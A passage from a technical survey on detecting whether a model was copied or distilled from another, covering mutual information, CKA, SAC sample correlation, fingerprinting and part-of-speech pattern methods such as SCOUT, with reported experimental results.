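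*FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) shows how a method can gain reliability by giving up its invariance to renamed labels. It used mutual information to match black-box image classifiers to known models, and tested more than 1,000 classifiers made by modifying 35 originals. Each classifier returned its top few labels out of 1,000, which gives too many combinations to estimate how often each pair of answers occurs. The method therefore reduced each answer to the position of the correct class in the list, or zero if it was missing, which left only a handful of values to count. But finding the correct class requires knowing which label the suspect model uses for it, so renaming the labels would defeat this version, even though renaming doesn't change mutual information itself.

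Maho and colleagues also note that if the images are too easy, every competent model gives the same answer and the investigator risks a false match. If the images are too hard, the answers become close to random and even a modified copy stops resembling its original. One of their selection methods for identifying models picks the images on which known models disagree most.

#### Scores that rise with the number of columns

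Canonical correlation can completely fail to distinguish a copy from an unrelated model. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a measure is invariant to every invertible linear map, it gives the same score for all outputs with at least as many independent columns as there are inputs, because some such map turns any of these tables into any other. The three-input example above has this problem. After subtracting the averages, two columns are enough to reproduce any pattern over three inputs, so canonical correlation would have been 1 for almost any suspect. An investigator who represented 200 answers by embeddings with 768 numbers each would also get 1 for practically every pair of models.

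Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights, then used each measure to match every layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the average of the canonical correlations and 10.6% for the average of their squares. Canonical correlation ignores the relative sizes of the columns, which carried useful information.

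CKA has a milder version of the same problem. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA score of 0.976 for two tables of independent random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. With so many columns, every row is strongly related to itself and almost unrelated to every other row, so both tables have the same pattern of row similarities, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Leaving out the diagonal and correcting for sample size reduced the score to 0.001.

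The correction didn't separate real language models nearly as well. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models, none derived from another, and still found corrected scores between 0.61 and 0.80. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, which suggests that training on similar material makes models organise inputs in similar ways. REEF had reported a much clearer gap, with an average CKA of 0.96 between Llama-2-7B and models derived from it and 0.24 between Llama-2-7B and unrelated models. When Tang and colleagues reran the method on 14 other models, the uncorrected averages were 0.84 for related pairs and 0.72 for unrelated pairs. The two groups overlapped even after correction. One Qwen3 base model scored higher with an unrelated Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than with its instruction-tuned version (0.674).

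CKA can still be useful for ranking. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), a benchmark of 34 models, REEF placed the right source first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. These tests need access to internal activity and look for models that share weights, so they would not identify the teacher in a distillation case. The same inflation of scores could affect any use of CKA on outputs with many columns, including text embeddings.

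Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any measure. They keep one model's outputs in place, shuffle the other's across the inputs, and recompute the score many times. Shuffling destroys any connection between the models but preserves the values and the number of rows and columns. They calculate the p-value from the share of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, with the same counting formula that Chen and Du use with shadow models. A small p-value rules out "no relationship at all", but two independently trained classifiers that both recognise cats would also pass this test easily. The investigator therefore still needs scores from unrelated models of similar quality.

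### Fitting the rule on some inputs and testing it on others

The investigator can try to work out what the transformation is, instead of choosing a measure that is unaffected by it. This produces an explicit rule that both sides can inspect and a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

The investigator first decides which kind of rule to allow, such as one-to-one renamings, and randomly splits the inputs into a fitting set and a test set. On the fitting set, they count how often each suspect label occurs with each teacher label and pick the renaming that produces the most matches. They then apply that renaming, unchanged, to the teacher's labels on the test set and measure how often the results match the suspect's labels.

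In the cat, dog and fox example, 300 photographs would be more than enough to find the cycle. On another 300, the rule would predict about 270 of the suspect's labels. If the suspect guessed at random, the best of the six possible renamings might match somewhat more than 33% of its labels on the fitting set, but only about 33% on new photographs. The risk of a chance match on a small fitting set grows quickly with the number of labels, because ten labels have more than 3.6 million possible renamings.

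The test set also exposes the case where every output is different. Mutual information then reaches its maximum, and a lookup table that pairs each teacher answer with the suspect's answer to the same input fits perfectly. The table fails on the test set because it makes no prediction for an answer it does not contain.

For numerical outputs, the rule might be a linear map that predicts the suspect's columns from the teacher's. The usual score is

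R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the suspect's average).

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Klabunde and colleagues describe a version for comparing networks that fits and scores the map on the same data. With enough columns, that version can reach 1 for unrelated models, as canonical correlation does. On new inputs, a map that fitted only chance patterns will usually score near or below zero.

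A fitted rule that works on the test set still doesn't prove distillation, because an independently trained classifier with different label names would also match after a simple renaming. Investigators should therefore fit a separate rule for each control model and treat the suspect's agreement as evidence only if it is clearly higher than the controls'.

For classifiers, the investigator can sharpen the test by fitting the renaming on photographs that the teacher labels correctly and testing it on those the teacher gets wrong. On the second set, an independently trained suspect will mostly give its own name for the correct class, while a copy will tend to give its own name for the teacher's mistake. If the copy in the example follows the teacher's mistakes as closely as its correct answers, it will repeat 90% of them under new names. The independent classifier with 95% accuracy would match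 only 2.5%. Real gaps will be smaller, because students don't learn every mistake and unrelated models often fail on the same difficult images. Still, this test makes the idea behind Godinot and colleagues' baseline usable when a suspect's labels have been renamed.

If an investigator tries renamings, linear maps and several more flexible rules, then reports whichever gives the highest test score, luck can also inflate that score. Gröger and colleagues describe the same problem for researchers who compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. They solve it by repeating the whole search on each shuffled version and comparing the real maximum with the maxima from those searches. An investigator can do the same with rules, or can keep a third set of inputs to test the chosen rule once.

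If the developer has merged categories, the investigator should predict the suspect's labels from the teacher's, not the other way round. When a suspect labels both cats and foxes as "other", the investigator can still predict its labels perfectly from the teacher's. The reverse prediction fails because "other" doesn't show whether the teacher's label was "cat" or "fox".

### Why text is harder

"Air scatters blue light more than red light" can be translated into French as "L'air diffuse davantage la lumière bleue que la lumière rouge". The two sentences share only the word "air" and have no two-word runs in common. A human reader can tell at once that they make the same point, but no formula turns one into the other, because a translator could have chosen several other French sentences, and a different English sentence could have led to this one.

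The same is true of paraphrasing and of a house style, where the developer rewrites answers to a set length and tone. For text, g is therefore partly random and usually loses information. No measure is exactly invariant to it. An investigator can only look for features that tend to survive it, and needs experiments to find out how many do.

| Change | What it usually alters | What often remains |
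|---|---|---|
| Translation | Almost every word, word order, sentence length | Facts, numbers, the order of points, choice of examples, factual mistakes |
| House style | Length, headings, greetings, tone | Main claims, the final answer, unusual examples |
| Paraphrase | Wording, sentence boundaries, sometimes the order of points | Meaning, the final answer, factual mistakes |

An investigator can partly undo a known transformation by putting both models' answers into a common form before comparing them. For example, the investigator could translate everything into English, remove greetings and headings, and then compute word overlap or embedding cosine. But a translation program tends to reuse certain words and phrasings, which will make answers from different models sound more alike, so the control models' answers must go through the same steps.

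Another approach converts text back into labels. Suppose the investigator asks each model for a short example of supply and demand in many settings, and records whether the example concerns food, housing or fuel. Translation will rarely change the category. With three categories and several hundred prompts, mutual information and held-out fitting work as they did for the photographs. They would even detect a developer's rule of replacing every food example with a housing example.

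The best features for detecting copying survive rewriting and differ between unrelated models. These requirements often conflict. The answer to an arithmetic problem survives almost any rewriting, but every competent model gives the same one. A phrase the model often uses may be distinctive, but a paraphrase removes it. Arbitrary choices, such as which example to use when dozens would do, come closest to meeting both requirements. Unusual factual errors can also meet them, although a careful developer may correct those before training.

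In principle, an investigator could fit g for text by training a rewriting model on pairs of teacher and suspect answers, then testing it on new prompts. But a model that can rewrite a paragraph in another language may also be able to answer the question itself, so it could predict the suspect's answer well without using the teacher's text. To control for this, the investigator can fit a second rewriting model using equally good answers from another model in place of the teacher's, and measure how much better the first one predicts the suspect's answers. If the improvement is no larger than it is for suspects known to be innocent, the rewriting model has learned the suspect's style or the subject matter, and the result is not evidence of copying from this particular teacher.

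## Comparing relations between outputs

An investigator who can't work out how a developer changed the outputs can compare the outputs within each model, then check whether both models give similar outputs for the same pairs of inputs. If a teacher gives nearly the same output for a particular image of a fox and a particular image of a dog, a student that learned from it probably will too, even if the developer renamed both classes.

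Some developers train the student to match how the teacher arranges examples relative to one another. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes this method, called relational distillation. Ordinary distillation doesn't train for this match, so only experiments can show how much of the teacher's arrangement the student picks up.

### How SAC works

Guan and colleagues turned this idea into a test for image classifiers, which they call SAC, short for sample correlation. It has four steps.

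1. Choose n inputs and collect both models' outputs, normally the probabilities for every class.
2. For each model separately, compute the cosine between its outputs for every pair of inputs. This gives an n × n matrix C.
3. Average the absolute differences between the two matrices: D = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |Cᵢⱼ(suspect) − Cᵢⱼ(teacher)|.
4. Treat the suspect as a copy if D is no greater than a threshold d.

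They suggest setting the threshold midway between the average distance for some unrelated models and the average distance for some copies that the investigator has trained. They leave the best choice of threshold to future work.

Suppose a teacher model and two suspect models each classify three photographs. The first suspect is a copy that shifts every output one place to the right. The second is unrelated but happens to agree with the teacher on the first and third photographs.

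| Photograph | Teacher | Shifted copy | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |

For the three photographs, the cosines between the copy's outputs and the teacher's are 0.26, 0.43 and 0.26, while the unrelated model's are 1, 0.54 and 1. A measure that compares outputs one photograph at a time would therefore misidentify the unrelated model as the copy.

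SAC reverses the order. The teacher's cosines are 0.99 between photographs 1 and 2, 0.26 between 1 and 3, and 0.28 between 2 and 3. Shifting every vector in the same way doesn't change the angles between them, so the copy has the same three values and its distance is zero. For the unrelated model, the first value drops to 0.40. This difference of 0.59 appears twice in the nine-entry matrix, so the distance is 2 × 0.59 / 9, or 0.13.

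However, SAC is sensitive to a model's confidence. Halving the copy's temperature as well squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Every photograph keeps its label, but the cosines between photographs with different labels fall to about 0.03 and 0.04, and the distance rises from zero to 0.11, almost as high as the unrelated model's. The copies used to set the threshold should therefore vary in confidence too.

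### Choosing inputs that separate copies from other models

Easy images are as unhelpful here as they are for mutual information, because all competent classifiers produce similar matrices for them. The investigator needs inputs on which independent models disagree but a copy still agrees with its teacher. Guan and colleagues offer two ways to find them.

SAC-w uses errors that the teacher shares with models distilled from it. The teacher's owner distills several surrogate models and keeps the training images that the teacher and all the surrogates misclassify. A mistake that passed to every surrogate will probably pass to an unknown student as well. The owner can also train some independent models and keep only those misclassified images that the independent models get right.

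SAC-m tests models on mixed images, made by cutting a patch out of one photograph, pasting it into another, and possibly flipping the result. These images have no obvious right answer, so independent models tend to respond to them differently. The method needs no surrogates and only 100 or 200 ordinary photographs. Preparing the test took 4.45 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for SAC-w.

To measure how much the inputs matter, Guan and colleagues compared mixed images with ordinary ones. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores closer to the teacher than a randomly chosen unrelated model does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For students that learned only from the teacher's labels, AUC was 1.00 with mixed images and 0.88 with ordinary ones. For copies that had also gone through adversarial training, it was 0.92 with mixed images and 0.78 with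 ordinary ones.

### The 2022 results on image classifiers

The main alternatives at the time were fingerprints made from adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify them. The same changes often fool a copy of that model. IPGuard uses such images near the teacher's decision boundary, where a small change switches the label. CAE uses images that fool copies of the teacher but not unrelated models. Both methods count how often the suspect gives the intended wrong label, so they compare outputs point by point.

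A copier can defeat them with adversarial training, which teaches the student to keep its answer despite such changes. In Guan and colleagues' version, the copier trains a student on the teacher's labels, then fine-tunes it for a few more passes on altered images, still with the teacher's labels. For one common network design, this lowered the student's accuracy from 86.2% to 83.6%, compared with 87.3% for the teacher.

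The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The teacher's owner got half of the training images and the copier got the other half. The copies and unrelated models used four network designs.

| How the copier made the suspect (AUC) | IPGuard | CAE | SAC-w | SAC-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the teacher's weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
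| Trained on the teacher's labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on labels, then adversarially | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Transferred the weights to new classes | not applicable | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After adversarial training, IPGuard and CAE did little better than guessing, while SAC still separated most or all of the copies. In the last row, the copier retrained the teacher for ten classes from another dataset, CIFAR-100. SAC can still run in this case because it doesn't match classes between the two models, whereas IPGuard and CAE need the original labels.

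Only the three middle rows concern distillation. In the first and last rows, the copier starts with the teacher's weights.

SAC also becomes much weaker against one kind of copy if the suspect returns only labels. Guan and colleagues then replace each label with artificial probabilities that give most of the weight to the chosen class and spread the rest evenly. The cosine between two outputs can then take only two values, one for "same label" and one for "different label", so the matrix loses all information about which other classes came close. SAC still detected every kind of student in the middle rows with an AUC of 1.0. On transferred copies, it scored 0.9 when the copier had retrained only the last layer, but 0.0 when the copier had retrained every layer. An AUC of 0.0 is worse than guessing, because practically every unrelated model came out closer to the teacher than the real copies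 did.

### Later tests

These older results come from small image classifiers, and later tests were less favourable. Godinot and colleagues reran several methods with 100 queries each and measured the share of copies each method caught at a 5% false-positive rate. Their simple baseline was their own check for whether the suspect repeats the teacher's mistakes.

| How the copier made the suspect (share caught) | IPGuard | Simple baseline | SAC |
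|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's probabilities | 64% | 78% | 81% |
| Trained on the teacher's labels | 12% | 46% | 59% |
| Trained on labels, then adversarially | 2% | 92% | 100% |

SAC seems to detect copies more easily when the copier tried to hide them, but this is probably because the last row comes only from Guan and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 models, while the other two also include classifiers of flowers and dog breeds. Godinot and colleagues found that copies and unrelated models are easier to tell apart in the CIFAR-10 set, which they consider especially well suited to SAC. The baseline's results suggest that SAC's success comes more from choosing difficult images than from comparing pairs. SAC still has the advantage of working when labels have been renamed.

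Using more queries doesn't necessarily help. SAC performed worse when Godinot and colleagues increased the number of queries from 100 to 400. They believe a larger set of queries makes any two models' matrices more alike, which narrows the gap between copies and unrelated models.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, report a more serious failure on datasets of flowers and dog breeds. SAC detected all eight students that learned from a teacher's outputs but none of 12 transferred copies, and it wrongly flagged 39.6% of 144 independent models. On dog breeds, its average distance was 0.079 for copies and 0.080 for independent models, leaving almost no room for a threshold between them. Shao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their datasets differ from Guan and colleagues'. Part of the gap between the two papers' results may also come from the measure, because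 an AUC of 1.00 requires only that the models be ranked correctly, while accusing a model of being a copy requires a threshold that works for a suspect of unknown origin. Still, a false-positive rate near 40% would make SAC unusable as evidence on models like these.

Shao and colleagues also show that a dishonest accuser could choose inputs that make independent models look like copies. The accuser alters each image slightly so that the teacher becomes more confident of the correct class. Independent models become more confident too, and their outputs converge. The researchers tried this on ModelDiff, a related method that compares a model's outputs for an image and its altered version. On dog breeds, the average distance to independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. Registering the images with a third party in advance doesn't prevent this, because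 the accuser can register the misleading ones. They propose requiring images whose pairwise scores encode a preset 256-bit pattern, which independent models are very unlikely to reproduce. In their tests, this caught every copy and flagged no independent model.

In *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition*, Guan, Liang and colleagues (2024) improved the inputs. They tried 14 ways of degrading photographs and found that JPEG compression worked best on average. On a task of recognising emotions in faces, the new version reached an AUC of 0.92 for students that learned only from labels, compared with 0.61 for IPGuard and 0.77 for CAE.

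An investigator can also get more information from a model that answers only yes or no by combining several of its answers. A face verification system reports whether two photographs show the same person, so the investigator pairs each test photograph with 50 others of that person and treats the 50 answers as one output vector. The average AUC was 0.98 across five kinds of copying. For distilled students it was 0.92, compared with 0.99 for CAE.

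Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, address distillation specifically and frame detection as a choice among candidate teachers. Their investigator has the student's weights and can query the teachers, but has no training data. A generator therefore creates images that the student classifies confidently, whereas SAC selects difficult ones. One of their scores rotates a teacher's outputs to fit the student's as closely as possible before taking cosines, so renaming the classes wouldn't hide the match. Another score, for text-to-image models, uses CKA to compare how each model's pictures relate to one another. They report that their method improves accuracy over the strongest alternative by 59.6% on CIFAR-10, 71.2% on the larger ImageNet collection and 20.0% for text-to-image models. These figures are for the complete method, which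 also uses point-by-point scores, so they don't show how much the relational scores contribute.

### What has carried over to language models

No published test appears to have used SAC to identify the teacher of a distilled language model. Related methods use parts of SAC, but they mainly test for reused weights.

*Beyond QA Matching* also compares each model with itself. Its method, BReF, gives a model a multiple-choice question, rewords it, and records how the probabilities of A, B, C and D change. It then compares the direction of these changes between two models on 25 questions to which both respond strongly. BReF ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases. Distinguishing parents from other members of the same model family was harder, with an AUC of 0.90.

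Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) borrow the choice of inputs instead in *Stemma: Induced Decision Regions Reveal LLM Provenance*, a separate work from Krishna and Jain's *STEMMA*. They select multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. With 40 such questions, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its base model's answers on 39, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10. With random questions, the counts were 32 and 21. Selecting the questions widened the gap from 11 to 29, but the method still compares answers one question at a time.

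The benchmark includes distilled models, but it tests whether the method finds a student's base model, not its teacher. For example, the correct match for a Mistral model trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs is Mistral.

An investigator could try SAC on text by embedding each model's answers and computing the cosines between answers to different prompts. The prompts would have to be chosen as carefully as the photographs. Any competent model will give similar answers to two questions about tax law and a different answer to one about birds, so the matrix of cosines would mostly reflect the questions' topics. Prompts that leave room for arbitrary choices are more promising. Because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the investigator would also need several answers to each prompt to separate the model's consistent tendencies from random variation.

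## Comparing sentence structure

An investigator can replace every word in text answers with its part of speech, which removes most of the subject matter, and then compare the grammar that is left. The rationale is that a student model learns its teacher's sentence patterns along with the content, and keeps using them when it answers new questions in different words.

### From words to tags

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word with its grammatical role. The usual set for English has 36 tags, such as NN for a singular noun, JJ for an adjective and IN for a preposition. One of the earlier sentences about the sky looks like this:

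| Air | scatters | blue | light | more | than | red | light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | VBZ | JJ | NN | RBR | IN | JJ | NN |

VBZ marks the verb form that follows "he" or "it", and RBR marks a comparative adverb. The first four tags form the pattern NN VBZ JJ NN. Shifting the four-tag window one word at a time gives four more patterns, ending with RBR IN JJ NN.

"Copper carries electric current better than stainless steel" produces the same five patterns as the first sentence, although the two share only the word "than" and are about different subjects. "Air scatters blue light more strongly than red" means the same as the first sentence but shares only two of its five patterns, because the extra adverb disrupts the other three. Tag patterns therefore stay the same when a word is replaced with another of the same grammatical type, but they can change when a paraphrase restructures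 the sentence.

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) introduced frequent tag patterns to measure how repetitive a model's writing is. Changing how randomly a model picks its words hardly affected how often these patterns appeared. When OLMo-7B summarised film reviews, between 95.8% and 97.8% of its summaries contained at least one of its common six-tag patterns at every sampling setting tested. The researchers also found that 76% of the patterns in model-written text occur in training data from before fine-tuning, compared with 35% for human-written text. Two models trained on the same web pages could therefore share patterns even if neither learned from the other.

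### What a student inherits

Jang and colleagues give an example of how much these habits differ between models. They asked several models how many flowers are still fresh if 18 vases hold nine flowers each and three flowers have wilted in each of a third of the vases. GPT-OSS-120B dropped subjects and articles ("Thus answer: 144 fresh flowers"), Llama-3.3-70B divided its work under headings such as "Step 1: Calculate", and Qwen-3-8B kept writing "let me". All of them reached 144, so comparing their final answers would show no difference.

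Models distilled from these teachers show the same habits on other mathematics problems. GPT-OSS's students wrote fragments such as "Simplify orig", Llama's wrote "Step 1: Understand", and Qwen's wrote "Okay, let me".

To check that this was more than a few striking phrases, Jang and colleagues generated new training answers from all three teachers with identical sampling settings and trained 19 students on them. They then measured how far training had moved each student's tag patterns from its base model's towards each candidate's. All 19 had moved furthest towards their real teacher. For the 17 students whose teachers could be swapped fairly, they also tried every possible reassignment of teachers among students with the same base model and training questions. Of the 15,552 possible assignments, the true one gave the largest average movement (p ≈ 0.00006). This is strong evidence that students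 inherit grammatical habits, at least immediately after training.

These habits are not all strictly grammatical. The tagger also labels punctuation and formatting symbols, and some of the most distinctive patterns come from stock phrases. For example, Llama-3-70B wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers to one set of problems. When Jang and colleagues removed the formatting, nine of Qwen-3-8B's ten most characteristic patterns stayed the same, but none of Llama-3.3-70B's did. The wording of Llama's step headings remained and produced different patterns. The students' shift towards their teachers was still measurable in the stripped text, so formatting was only part of the evidence.

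### Finding the teacher of GPT-2 students

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use tag patterns to identify teachers. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the five candidate teachers were two Llama 3 models, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma2-9B. Every teacher produced training data for summarising, answering questions and following general instructions. For the question-answering tasks, the students learned from the teachers' reasoning as well as their answers.

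The first approach measured direct similarity, using the cosine between word counts and BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings. A classifier that saw only these scores had an average AUC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. On one set of science questions, the student of the 8-billion-parameter Llama was slightly closer to the larger Llama (a word-count cosine of 0.56) than to its own teacher (0.54).

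They then tried perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. A teacher should assign high probability, and therefore low perplexity, to its own student's writing, but this did not hold reliably. Gemma, for example, assigned high perplexities to film-review summaries from its own student.

For the third method, they collected the 50 most common four-tag patterns across all the teachers' texts and recorded which ones appeared in each text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the teachers from these records, then applied it to text from the students. For comparison, they trained similar classifiers on runs of one to four words, and a BERT language model on the text itself.

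| Task | BERT | Word runs | Tag patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN-DailyMail) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Medical summaries (PubMed) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Film-review summaries (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| QuaRel | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Random guessing among five teachers would give an accuracy of 0.20, so tag patterns carry information about the teacher. They beat word runs on every task except Alpaca, where word runs did slightly better.

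However, word runs also scored well above chance. Averaged over the seven tasks, tag patterns reached 0.60 and word runs 0.54, and this gap is much smaller than the gap between either classifier and chance. Most of the improvement over direct similarity therefore seems to come from learning which features distinguish the teachers, and less from switching from words to grammar.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with current models, found that word features identified model families better than style features did. It trained classifiers to tell eight families apart, where chance is 12.5%. Accuracy was 60.7% with style features, which included tag patterns, and 80.1% with word features. After another model had paraphrased every answer in full, accuracy fell to 53.3% for style and 68.2% for words, a slightly smaller proportional loss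 for style. The experiment matched text to the model that wrote it, which is easier than matching a student's text to its teacher, so it does not contradict the GPT-2 results. But it is evidence against any general claim that grammar survives rewriting while word choice disappears.

Modarres and colleagues also show that students only partly inherit their teachers' style. In three teacher–student pairs, a classifier using style features could tell the student's text from the teacher's between 68% and 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An investigator can therefore expect a suspect model to write more like its teacher than like the other candidate teachers, but not exactly like it.

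### How SCOUT calibrates distances

A candidate teacher can look close to the suspect because its writing is close to every model's. Rawat and colleagues ranked four candidates by word overlap, and their results fit this explanation. The ranking identified the teacher for every student of Llama-3.3-70B, a third of the students of Qwen-3-8B and none of the students of GPT-OSS-120B. A test on only the Llama students would have shown no errors.

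Jang and colleagues designed SCOUT to correct for this. It needs only the text that the suspect and the candidates write in response to the same prompts.

1. **Build a profile for each candidate.** The investigator tags the first 2,000 characters of every answer and counts runs of three, four and five tags. Averaging a candidate's counts over all prompts, 200 per set in the main tests, gives its profile. A habit that recurs across answers stands out, while one unusual answer has little effect.
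2. **Drop common patterns.** For each pattern, the investigator divides the spread of its frequency across candidates by its average frequency. Suppose four candidates use one pattern at rates of 2.0%, 2.1%, 1.9% and 2.0%, and another at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 1.7%. The ratios are about 0.04 and 1.4, so only the second pattern helps tell the candidates apart. SCOUT discards the 15% of patterns with the lowest ratios.
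3. **Measure distances.** The distance between an answer and a profile is 1 minus the cosine between their pattern counts. The investigator averages this over the suspect's answers.
4. **Centre and scale.** The investigator also measures how far the other candidates' answers are from each profile, subtracts their average distance from the suspect's, and divides by their spread.

For suspect S and candidate T, the calibrated score is

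Z(S,T) = [D(S,T) − μ(T)] / σ(T),

where D is the suspect's average distance to T's profile, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the other candidates' distances to that profile. A negative score means that the suspect is closer to T than the other candidates usually are.

Suppose the suspect is at a distance of 0.20 from candidate A and 0.30 from candidate B.

| | Suspect's distance | Other models' average | Spread | Calibrated score |
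|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Candidate B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −3 |

The suspect is closer to A than to B by raw distance, but this is weak evidence for A because other models are almost as close to A. The suspect is much closer to B than other models are, so B is the stronger match by calibrated score. The score also depends on how much the other models' distances vary. If their distances to A varied by only 0.002, being 0.01 closer than average would be remarkable, and A would be the stronger match with a score of −5.

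SCOUT then measures the gap between the best and second-best scores, which is 2.8 in the example. The investigator names B as the teacher if the gap exceeds a threshold set using students with known teachers, and abstains otherwise.

### Tests after further training

Developers often train a distilled model further before releasing it, which could weaken its resemblance to its teacher. Jang and colleagues tested this on 12 public models derived from two that DeepSeek itself had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Various groups had trained those two further, mostly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying text to copy. The further training included more R1 text for only two of the 12.

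The test used two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversation prompts, with ten candidate teachers for each set. The competing methods included the GPT-2 study's classifier and two language models used to pick the candidate whose style was closest to the suspect's. The strongest competitor was Rawat and colleagues' reference-based method, which measures how much more probability the suspect assigns to a candidate's text than an earlier checkpoint did.

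| Descendants correctly matched to R1, out of 12 | Maths: OpenMathInstruct | Maths: s1 | Conversation: OASST1 | Conversation: Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reference-based, checkpoint from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Reference-based, checkpoint from after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Classifier on tag patterns | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
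| Solar as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

On mathematics, reference-based detection matched SCOUT when it had the right checkpoint, but it found only three of the 12 when the checkpoint had already learned from R1. SCOUT avoids this risk because it uses no checkpoint.

The conversation results favour SCOUT far more, and calibration by centring and scaling explains most of its success. Without it, the same tag distances identified R1 for only two descendants on OASST1 and one on Dolly. With calibration, SCOUT matched an average of 11.7 of the 12 descendants to R1 using only five random prompts from Dolly.

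All 12 models share one teacher, R1, and come from only two distilled parents, so the perfect score is evidence that R1's habits survive many kinds of later training, but not strong evidence about other teachers. SCOUT also had to choose one of the ten candidates, even for the two base models from before distillation. It correctly chose a candidate other than R1 for both, but an investigator who believed that answer would have accused the wrong company.

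The conversation results also depend on how many common patterns SCOUT discards. At 10% or 15%, it matched all 12 descendants on both prompt sets. When it discarded none, it matched one on OASST1 and three on Dolly, and at 25% it matched only one on OASST1. Jang and colleagues call 10% to 15% a stable region and use 15% throughout. That range is narrow, and an investigator with a real suspect model can't check which setting gives the right answer, so they would have to choose one before seeing any results.

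### Tests with the teacher removed

The second group of tests allowed methods to abstain. Jang and colleagues used 19 students trained on mathematics and 19 trained on conversation, each with about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen-3-8B. Gemma-3-27B was a fourth candidate that had taught none of them. A detection counted only if the method identified the right teacher on two sets of prompts. The researchers then removed the teacher from the candidate pool, which made abstaining the right response.

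The table gives two counts of false acceptances out of 19. The researchers set the threshold for the first count using students with other base models, and the threshold for the second using students of other teachers. The judges had no threshold, so each judge's two counts are the same.

| Method | Maths students detected | Maths false acceptances | Conversation students detected | Conversation false acceptances |
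|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 and 0 | 15 | 0 and 0 |
| Reference-based | 11 | 3 and 10 | 13 | 5 and 12 |
| Classifier on tag patterns | 14 | 11 and 11 | 11 | 0 and 0 |
| Mistral as judge | 15 | 6 and 6 | 12 | 3 and 3 |
| Solar as judge | 15 | 4 and 4 | 15 | 5 and 5 |

SCOUT detected the most mathematics students and tied for the most conversation students. It was the only method with no false acceptances in either group. The reference-based method detected more conversation students than mathematics students here, so its failure on the R1 descendants' conversation answers does not mean that it fails on conversation in general.

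SCOUT made no false acceptances among 19 students, but this is weak evidence that its false-positive rate is low. A method that wrongly accepted 15% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 19. Every suspect in this test had also learned from some model, so the result doesn't show how often SCOUT would flag a model that wasn't distilled from any other.

Requiring two prompt sets to agree was also important. With the teacher removed from the candidates, some mathematics students passed SCOUT's significance test on one set of prompts, in one case with a corrected p-value of about one in a million. SCOUT rejected these matches only because the other set did not confirm the same candidate. This safeguard failed when SCOUT discarded 25% of patterns instead of 15%. It then wrongly accepted a candidate for 13 of the 19 mathematics students with one way of setting the threshold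 and for all 19 with the other. At 50%, it again accepted none. Because the error rate changes so sharply with this setting, the method is hard to trust on models unlike those in the test.

### Dependence on the candidate pool

SCOUT's calibrated scores measure closeness relative to the other candidates, so adding or removing a candidate can change the result even if the suspect's answers stay the same. Suppose three other models were in the pool when the suspect scored −3 for candidate B. The investigator then adds one of B's students, at an average distance of 0.15 from B. The average for B falls from 0.45 to 0.375 and the spread grows from 0.05 to about 0.14, so the suspect's score for B weakens to about −0.5, which no longer looks unusual.

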